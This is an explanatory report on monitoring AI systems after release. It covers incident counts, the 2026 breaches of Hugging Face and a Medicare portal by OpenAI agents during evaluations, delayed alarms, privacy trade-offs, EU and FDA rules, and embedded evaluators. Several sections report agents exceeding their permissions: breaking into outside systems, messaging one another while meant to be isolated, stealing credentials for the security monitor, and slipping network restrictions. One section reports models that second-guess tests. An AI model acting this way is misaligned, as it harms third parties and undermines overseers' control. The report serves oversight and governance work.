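If use of AI doubled over the year and the share of harms recorded stayed the same, harm per use fell by about 22%. If use grew by only 20%, harm per use rose by about 29%. If use and harm per use stayed constant, a rise in the share recorded from 10% to 15.5% would explain the whole increase. Use of AI and press interest in it were both growing, so the count alone can't show whether the systems became safer.

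The count also depends on what a database treats as an incident. The OECD's monitor has recently averaged more than 300 incidents a month, nearly as many as the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Harm spread thinly over many people may not appear in either database. If a chatbot gives 10,000 people slightly bad advice about their pensions, there may be no single case for a journalist to write about. A simple count gives a death the same weight as an embarrassing customer-service reply.

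Participants in the NIST workshops said that companies lack incentives to disclose incidents, and that most users who answer pop-up surveys are unhappy. Help Net Security itself links the rise in incidents to wider use of AI.

A database is much more useful to someone who reads the reports than to someone who only counts them. One well-documented case of a chatbot encouraging a delusion shows that this can happen, and a developer can then search its own logs for similar cases. Dividing the number of cases it finds by the number of conversations searched gives a rate, which the public count doesn't provide.

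### Observing the product itself

Monitoring measures the system that people actually use, which may differ considerably from the version that researchers test. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* also compared GPT-4o in ChatGPT with the version OpenAI offers to developers, which OpenAI's documentation presents as a way to evaluate the model in the chat product. The developers' version showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, while the ChatGPT version referred the simulated user to outside help 40 times as often. The sample was small, but a researcher who tested only the developers' version would have badly misjudged ChatGPT. OpenAI's logs record what ChatGPT said to users, including the effects of any instructions, filters or memories.

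Logs can also roughly indicate who is using a system. One workshop participant noted that the stakes change if the users turn out to be children or doctors. A homework helper may need very different safeguards if half its conversations happen after midnight and are about loneliness.

Only data from actual use can show how often harm occurs. A test might find that a chatbot gives bad advice in 1% of conversations about mixing medicines. If 500 people a day ask about that, the developer should expect about five bad answers a day, and if 500,000 ask, about 5,000. The developer might correct the problem in the next release if the number is five, but switch the feature off immediately if it is 5,000.

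## What continuous monitoring misses

A developer can switch off a dangerous feature only after it learns of the danger. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems, and the two companies often found out long afterwards.

### How late the discoveries came

The table gives the dates of three sets of incidents. The Medicare breach is dated in US time, but it was already 19 June in Australia.

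| | Event | Discovery | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents** | 11–13 July | Hugging Face: by 13 July; OpenAI: 20 July | Hugging Face: 16 July; OpenAI: 21 July |
| **Breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal by an OpenAI agent** | 18 June | OpenAI: by 12 August | To the government: 10 September; to the public: 24 September |
| **Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations** | From April | In a later review of transcripts | 30 July |

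Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. The agents last acted on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that by then the agents had run their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts. Its real-time monitoring therefore came too late to prevent the break-in, but early enough to limit it.

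OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. According to OpenAI's later technical report, an alert on 19 July about unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network led its staff to credentials stolen from Hugging Face. The next day the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to detect it, and might have taken longer if the agents had not also broken into OpenAI's systems.

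The Medicare breach took much longer to come to light. An agent researching medical spending got past the portal's restrictions and accessed non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the files held aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

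Government emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays at both OpenAI and the government. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI emailed the government 29 days later, at an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first looked at the email about a day and a half after it arrived, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

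OpenAI therefore knew about the breach for at least 43 of the 97 days that passed before the public announcement. Better monitoring could not have shortened that part of the delay. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had learnt "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The government's own systems had not detected the breach either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why.

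The earliest break-in during Anthropic's misconfigured tests happened in April, at least three months before Anthropic disclosed the problem. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

These cases can't show how often monitoring fails. If a monitor stops an agent within seconds, nobody gets hurt and newspapers rarely report it, so public incidents probably overrepresent problems that were caught late.

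### What the records made possible

Good records let the companies work out afterwards what happened. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, and AI analysis reconstructed the timeline in hours instead of days. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing what Information Age describes as billions of training and evaluation runs. If OpenAI had deleted those records after 30 days, it might never have found the breach.

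Reviewing old records can also show a developer what to look for next time. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI revised that monitoring after studying this attack, so the claim is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch other kinds of attack.

New incidents are a fairer test of monitoring. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* (2026) reports that after OpenAI added real-time monitoring to its training and tests, it told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours, compared with twelve weeks for the Medicare breach. This is a large improvement, but it is only one case, and the monitoring did not prevent the new breach.

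### Agents that act before release

A record of every ChatGPT conversation would not have included the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were taking cyber tests inside OpenAI, with some of the usual customer safeguards switched off. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. The Medicare breach also happened inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement, as reported by the Guardian, that its models had accessed the Australian sites "during internal training and evaluation".

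Monitoring an AI agent only from its public release is too late, because an agent with internet access can harm members of the public before then.

OpenAI already had a tool that might have helped. Customers who use its coding agent can have a second model review risky actions before the agent carries them out. OpenAI tried this reviewer on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. The company now aims to monitor the reasoning and actions of its models wherever they can use tools, including in training.

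A developer can remove most of this limit by spending more, because it already has access to its own training and test runs and no customer's privacy is at stake. But this may be expensive. According to the headline of an earlier Bot Mutiny report, OpenAI says that reviewing its agents' activity costs over $500,000 a day, which would be more than $180 million a year at that rate. Even well-funded monitoring will miss things, because capable models may act in ways that avoid detection.

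### Use that the developer cannot see

The developer of an open-weight model has no logs from people who run it on their own computers. Hugging Face's investigation of the attack is a harmless example. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines so that no stolen credentials would leave its systems. GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, would have had no way of seeing this, or of seeing the attackers if they had used the model the same way.

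A developer cannot monitor copies of an open-weight model that strangers run in private, however much money or access it has. Many businesses, however, rent these models from hosting services, which can keep logs. Potential victims can also monitor their own systems. Hugging Face detected the attack without knowing which model was behind it, and a company that sells synthetic DNA can screen orders regardless of who or what designed the sequence. These defences are useful, but they catch an attack at its target, often after much unseen preparation.

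Businesses that use closed models can be nearly as hard to observe. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information, and that they may be unable to share it because they promised business customers privacy. Employees also use AI through personal accounts, which their employers can't see.

Splitting the evidence among the organizations that use a model makes rare faults look like isolated accidents. Suppose 50 banks use the same model, each has 20,000 conversations a month with it, and one conversation in 100,000 goes badly wrong. In a given month, each bank has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one case. Together the banks would see about ten, which should be enough for somebody to notice a pattern. The banks could solve much of this problem by reporting the number and type of failures to the developer, without sharing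 any conversations.

Outside investigators depend on the developer for access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings from six days at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face could not have found this out from its own logs. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, took no payment from OpenAI and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts.

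But OpenAI asked Wijk and colleagues to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and it could remove non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their remit did not include OpenAI's own investigation, so OpenAI's account remains the main evidence of when it noticed the attack and why it did not notice sooner.

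This limit exists almost entirely because outsiders lack access to the developer's records. A developer could give them an ongoing right to see those records, perhaps by having evaluators work inside the company, and a government could require it to do so.

### What privacy costs

The logs most useful for monitoring are also the most dangerous to keep, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and affairs, which makes the stored conversations worth stealing. In 2022, a breach at the Australian health insurer Medibank compromised the personal and health claims data of about 9.7 million current and former customers, according to Cyprus Mail.

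Rao and colleagues cite a warning that, even after names are removed, timestamps and details of what an AI agent did could identify its user. They also note that activity logs may contain personal data that companies can't legally share without consent.

Companies can protect people's privacy better by publishing only totals and averages, but averages hide short or concentrated problems. Suppose 0.1% of a chatbot's answers are normally harmful, and a faulty update raises the rate to 1% for one day. The average for a 30-day month rises only to 0.13%, which could easily pass for ordinary variation. Or suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, including 300 of the 2,000 that teenagers held in Welsh. The harm rate for the teenagers' Welsh conversations is 15%, but a report that gave only the overall rate would show 0.1%.

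Staff can monitor a system without reading every conversation by reviewing only those that a classifier flags. A hospital can run the monitor on its own computers, so that patients' questions never reach the developer. A company can also delete unflagged conversations quickly and keep flagged ones longer, though it would then lose evidence of any problem the classifier missed.

Funding can improve these tools, but letting more people read the logs worsens the conflict between monitoring and privacy, because each additional reader is another risk to users. Some conflict will remain however good the tools become, because finding the one user who is planning a poisoning eventually requires somebody to single out a person and read what they wrote.

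### Harm that cannot be undone

Monitoring mostly works by cutting harm short. If a shop's chatbot wrongly gives away $1,000 a day in refunds, discovering the fault after three days instead of thirty saves $27,000. But if a chatbot teaches someone to grow a dangerous virus, discovering it even an hour later does little to limit the harm. The developer can close the account and call the police, but it can't make the person forget what they learned.

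Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is also a poor way to estimate its likelihood. By the same calculation as for clean trials, five years without a catastrophe are compatible with a constant annual chance of up to 45%. No responsible company would accept that risk, but a monitor that counted only catastrophes would have shown a perfect record. If a catastrophe did occur, the company would learn too late that its estimate was wrong.

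Monitoring can still help people learn from smaller incidents before a large one. Airlines investigate near misses for this reason, and the attack on Hugging Face may have served a similar purpose, since it led OpenAI to search its records and strengthen its controls. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot but adds that it "might be the last one we get". Near misses help only with disasters that resemble them, and someone who uses a chatbot to plan a biological attack may cause no smaller incident first.

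A filter that blocks a dangerous answer before the user sees it is a stronger defence than observation alone, because it acts before the harm. But a developer that relies on one has to know how often it fails. If the harm could be catastrophic, the developer can't wait to learn this from real failures, so it has to test the filter by attacking it. More money would pay for better filters and more thorough tests, but neither money nor access would make it safe to rely on observation alone.

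### Alarms that did not stop the agents

OpenAI had warnings weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. According to its technical report, an internal team noticed around 26 May that an agent had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, and staff traced it to a cyber evaluation. The responders on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Another alert came on 5 July, after agents had taken control of an internal software service and brought it down. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents broke into Hugging Face four days later.

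The June alert came two weeks before the attack, so an earlier alarm would not necessarily have helped. OpenAI says that, in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the agents were communicating with one another. Hugging Face had a milder version of the same problem. Several of its security tools produced signals, noze reports, but nobody combined them or treated them as urgent enough during the attack.

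OpenAI responded much faster on 19 July, but the agents still moved faster than the responders. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43 the agents stole credentials that let them read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert.

OpenAI has since changed how it responds to serious alarms from the system that monitors its models' reasoning and actions. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The 19 July evaluation continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, it should have stopped by about 13:03, before the agents read the secrets.

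An agent can still do a lot in an hour. noze counts 7,677 actions on the busiest day of the attack, or about 320 an hour. OpenAI is therefore also building a way to end an evaluation automatically if the staff it alerts do not respond quickly. False alarms will interrupt legitimate work, but losing an afternoon's test results is usually better than a break-in at another company.

Many organisations have not decided what to do after an alarm. A participant in the workshops run by Rao and colleagues said it was unclear what the plan was after somebody detected an anomaly. A company can hire night staff and install a reliable off switch, but only its leaders or a law can give those staff the authority to use it when a pause would delay a product. Outsiders usually have even less power. A researcher who sees a chatbot giving dangerous advice can report it, but then has to wait for somebody at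 the company to read the report.

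## How testing and monitoring are combined in rules and practice

Monitoring is more useful when people have decided in advance how to respond to an alarm. The usual approach is to test a system before release, record the conditions under which the result holds, monitor those conditions during use, and retest when one of them fails. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that AI companies' policies commonly set a timetable for evaluations, for example before deployment, during training and after deployment.

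OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets Californian and EU rules, commits it to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might undermine that justification. These conditions are easy to omit, because a test report can include a score without any mention of what would make it obsolete. The framework also treats a one-time capability test as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

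### A shop gives its agent a refund tool

Suppose an online shop has a customer-service agent that answers questions and looks up orders. The shop tested it for false and rude replies before launch, and it passed. Now the shop wants the agent to pay refunds of up to $200. The earlier test didn't check whether someone could trick the agent into paying out money, because the agent couldn't make payments then.

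Adding the new tool triggers a new test. Under the shop's rules, nobody may connect the agent to anything that spends money or changes records until it passes. The shop builds a copy of its order system and sends the agent 3,000 different refund requests, many of them fraudulent. To pass, the agent must be shown, with 95% confidence, to make at most one wrongful refund per 1,000 requests. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 requests without a mistake are just enough. One mistake would raise the upper bound to about 1.6 per 1,000, and the agent would fail. The shop has to fix the number of requests beforehand, because adding more until the agent passes would make the 95% figure too high.

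The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake can do. With 2,000 requests a day, one mistake per 1,000 requests costs the shop up to $400 a day. The shop may well accept that, but probably not the same error rate from an agent that could delete customers' accounts.

The agent passes, and the shop lists what has to stay true for the result to hold:

| Condition | How the shop checks it | What it does if the condition fails |
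|---|---|---|
| **The model is the same** | Supplier's notices and a daily set of fixed questions | Repeats the whole test |
| **The agent has no other new tools** | The shop's own change log | Tests the new tool before connecting it |
| **Customers give familiar reasons for refunds** | Staff read 50 random refund conversations a day | Adds the new reasons to the test |
| **Refunds stay below 120 an hour** | Automatic count | Switches off the refund tool and investigates |

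The agent normally pays about 80 refunds an hour. Three weeks later, somebody posts a false story online that reliably gets a refund, and the hourly count reaches 140. The duty manager can switch off the refund tool without asking anyone, while the agent carries on answering questions. Only the head of fraud can switch the tool back on, after the agent passes the old test and a new one that includes the false story.

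The 60 extra refunds cost the shop at most $12,000. With only a weekly review, the same trick could have cost about $2 million. More patient fraudsters might take only ten extra refunds an hour, which would not set off the alarm. But about one refund in nine would then be fraudulent, so the staff who read 50 conversations a day would probably see the same story in five or six of them.

### What European law requires

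The shop chose its own rules, but the EU's AI Act will require some companies to monitor their systems. Article 72 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people for loans. A provider must have a monitoring plan and must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements.

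Article 72 requires monitoring in proportion to the risks, but it sets no interval and doesn't require real-time results. Much of the data will have to come from the provider's customers. Under Article 26, they must also monitor the system and assign people with the necessary competence and authority to oversee it. If customers have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. A bank could therefore have a legal duty to stop using a faulty loan system even if the provider wanted more time to investigate.

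These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and lending, and a year later for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect before the new dates.

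Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. According to European Commission guidelines quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), they must assess and mitigate systemic risk "continuously for each model throughout its entire lifecycle". The guidelines allow developers to combine ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions, so periodic retesting can meet part of the requirement.

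The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the Act. METR turned the code into a sample policy for an imaginary developer. The developer would carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market and again whenever the model's capabilities, propensities or configuration changed materially. It would also reassess its most capable models at least every six months.

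During development, the imaginary company would run lighter tests after each doubling of effective computing power, after each stage of further training, and before giving the model new tools. The doubling rule would trigger tests about twice as often as the fourfold rule in Anthropic's 2023 framework. The sample policy leaves a blank where the company should justify its choice of triggers. METR does not present the policy as its own recommendation.

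Developers give the EU's AI Office the results in a model report. OpenAI promises to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Its examples are further training that changes the model's capabilities, a new use or integration that increases risk, and a serious incident. It will also decide every six months whether its most capable models need updated reports.

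OpenAI lists three exceptions to the six-monthly update, and METR's sample policy contains similar ones. A developer can skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the current model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. The third exception is for models that haven't changed. METR's version covers changes in capabilities, propensities and affordances (which include the tools a model can use), while OpenAI's mentions only material changes in capabilities.

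A fixed six-month review is useful because it can catch changes that nobody recognised as important. A model that had started flattering its users, or had gained access to their email, might have no new capabilities and so qualify for OpenAI's exception. OpenAI's other triggers should cover the email access if it materially increased the risk, but somebody at the company would have to recognise the increase.

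### Turning requirements into measurements

A law may require a system to be accurate and unbiased without specifying how to measure accuracy or bias. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes a specification meant to solve this problem, ETSI TS 104 008, from a European standards organisation. A company first collects the requirements for one AI system from laws, standards, contracts and its own policies. It then works out how the system might fail to meet each requirement, and chooses metrics and thresholds that software can check.

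An assessment cycle starts on a schedule or after an event such as a model update, a shift in the data or a drop in performance. The software gathers evidence from logs, test results, model parameters and data samples, and compares it with the thresholds. It then updates the conformity status and links to the evidence for each requirement. If the company makes a correction, the next cycle checks whether it worked. The records also name the people responsible for deciding how to reduce each system's risks.

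The shop could use this method to check that its agent treats customers fairly. It might require that approval rates for comparable refund requests in English and Polish differ by no more than two percentage points. If a model update widened the gap to five points, the status would change at the next cycle, perhaps the same night. An annual audit might not find the problem until many months later.

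Somebody has to choose the two-point limit and decide which requests are comparable before the automation can begin. If they choose poorly, the status could stay green for years while Polish customers get worse treatment. The company being audited also defines the metrics and runs the cycles. It may judge the results itself or give an outside auditor access to them, but even the auditor starts from measurements the company designed. An auditor who can challenge the choice of metrics is therefore more useful than one who only checks the numbers.

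### Changes approved in advance

A company that frequently updates its system also needs to know which updates require a fresh assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers settle some of this beforehand by submitting a predetermined change control plan with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

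For example, the plan for a program that looks for tumours in lung scans might let the manufacturer retrain it for a new brand of scanner, provided that the new version finds at least 94% of the tumours in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than before. If the manufacturer wanted to offer the program for children's scans, which the plan did not mention, it would need to apply to the FDA again.

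Article 43 of the EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. But if a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider set out at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

Such a plan would suit the shop's refund agent, which has one job and produces results people can check, but it would work much less well for a general chatbot. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that most AI risk-management standards were written for narrow systems, and that explicitly stating a system's intended use is a key early step in safety risk management. The lung program's intended use fits in a sentence, but ChatGPT's is harder to state because its users may want help with anything from a wedding speech to a tax return.

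A developer also can't list all the effects of further training in advance. For example, a model trained to write better code may become better at breaking into computers. A plan for the manufacturer's own changes doesn't cover a jailbreak that outsiders invent or a sudden rise in requests for medical advice. The FDA can keep a device off the market, but American law doesn't generally require a chatbot developer to get a regulator's approval before release. A developer could write a similar plan voluntarily, but there might be no one outside the company with the power to reject it.

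### What the companies review, and when

Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic assesses the dangers from its models and its protections against them in periodic Risk Reports. METR has reviewed several of these reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines one section of the February report and considers whether Anthropic provided adequate information for its claims. That section relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and a staff survey. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but most readers have to rely on the company's summary and METR's opinion of it.

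Outside review also takes time. In mid-October, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio was still reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August report.

A report can at least show how old its evidence is. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March, so a reader in December can see that the evidence is nine months old. The report covers the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, and each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time.

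OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes reviews organised by stage, covering research, internal deployment and external deployment. The reviews begin during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument about the risks, as used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that standard aspirational for now.

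GPT-6 Astra next had to pass OpenAI's alignment evaluation before broader internal use. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards to the company's leaders before a public release, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. After release, OpenAI may run lighter tests when it updates the model or has reason to believe the risks have materially changed.

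A model can also fail between reviews. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to get past its network restrictions. OpenAI says it then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a manually triggered control that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

Monitoring can also show how far to trust the tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, reports on models that often engage in "metagaming" (roughly, second-guessing what a test is for). These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what people usually fear from evaluation awareness. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were a reasonable guide to which model was better, but a poor guide to how often a model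 would ignore a warning.

OpenAI also gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to search for ways a model might misbehave. When they find a problem that the existing tests miss, OpenAI's researchers confirm it and write a fixed test for it, as the shop did with the false refund story. They can then check later models for the same fault without waiting for it to turn up again.

### Evaluators inside the companies

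In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to bring independent evaluators into the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised evaluators "employee-like access," according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-level access and would publish its risk assessments. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly question these without revealing the redacted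 content.

Customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture remain off limits. METR can therefore check Anthropic's tests and internal use of Claude much better than it can check what happens in customers' conversations. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom for now. SecureBio, for example, is in the lowest of three planned tiers. Evaluators in that tier study narrow questions and need approval to publish.

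OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which involves four organisations. The table draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and on the terms that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
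| **Goodfire** | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| **METR** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| **Transluce** | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |

This work is useful, but the assessors see far less than an employee could. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen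 these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

thezvi makes what is probably the more serious criticism, that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Experts who grade companies from the outside mostly have to take such claims on trust. An evaluator inside the company could find out whether the alignment evaluation had ever held back a model, or whether staff had simply moved the threshold.

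Evaluators are called "embedded" because of the access they have, however long they stay. Transluce's six-week study is a one-off evaluation with unusually good access, and its results may not apply to a model that OpenAI trains next summer. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow it with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, which would be a step towards periodic review. METR's work at Anthropic could become a form of continuous oversight if it lasts.

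The companies also choose their evaluators, which may discourage harsh findings. Publication rights help counter this, though Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers at least know that something is missing.

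### Matching the evidence to the decision

The last table suggests which measure best informs each of six decisions, and how old the evidence can be and still be useful. The ages are rough judgements, not legal limits, and a known change that affects the risk immediately makes earlier reassuring results unreliable. The three-month limit for buyers assumes that they can't see the supplier's changes. If there is a 10% chance each month of a change that matters, a pass has about a 73% chance of still holding after three months. Regulators can use somewhat older evidence about capabilities, partly because results for closed models can give several months' warning of what open-weight models may be able to do.

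| Decision | Most useful measure | Maximum useful age |
|---|---|---|
| **Release a model** | Static tests of the exact version, with and without safeguards | Until the model, its tools or its safeguards change |
| **Restrict an account or feature** | Real-time monitoring | Seconds to hours, depending on how fast the harm spreads |
| **Withdraw a model or update** | Continuous monitoring, with a retest against the previous version if time allows | Hours to a few days |
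| **Compare companies** | Governance indicators, alongside test results for their current models | About six months for practices; until the next major release for test results |
| **Buy a system** | Static tests of the version on offer, in the buyer's own setup | About three months if the buyer can't see changes |
| **Regulate** | Governance indicators, incident investigations and trends from periodic retesting | About a year for practices; six months for capabilities |
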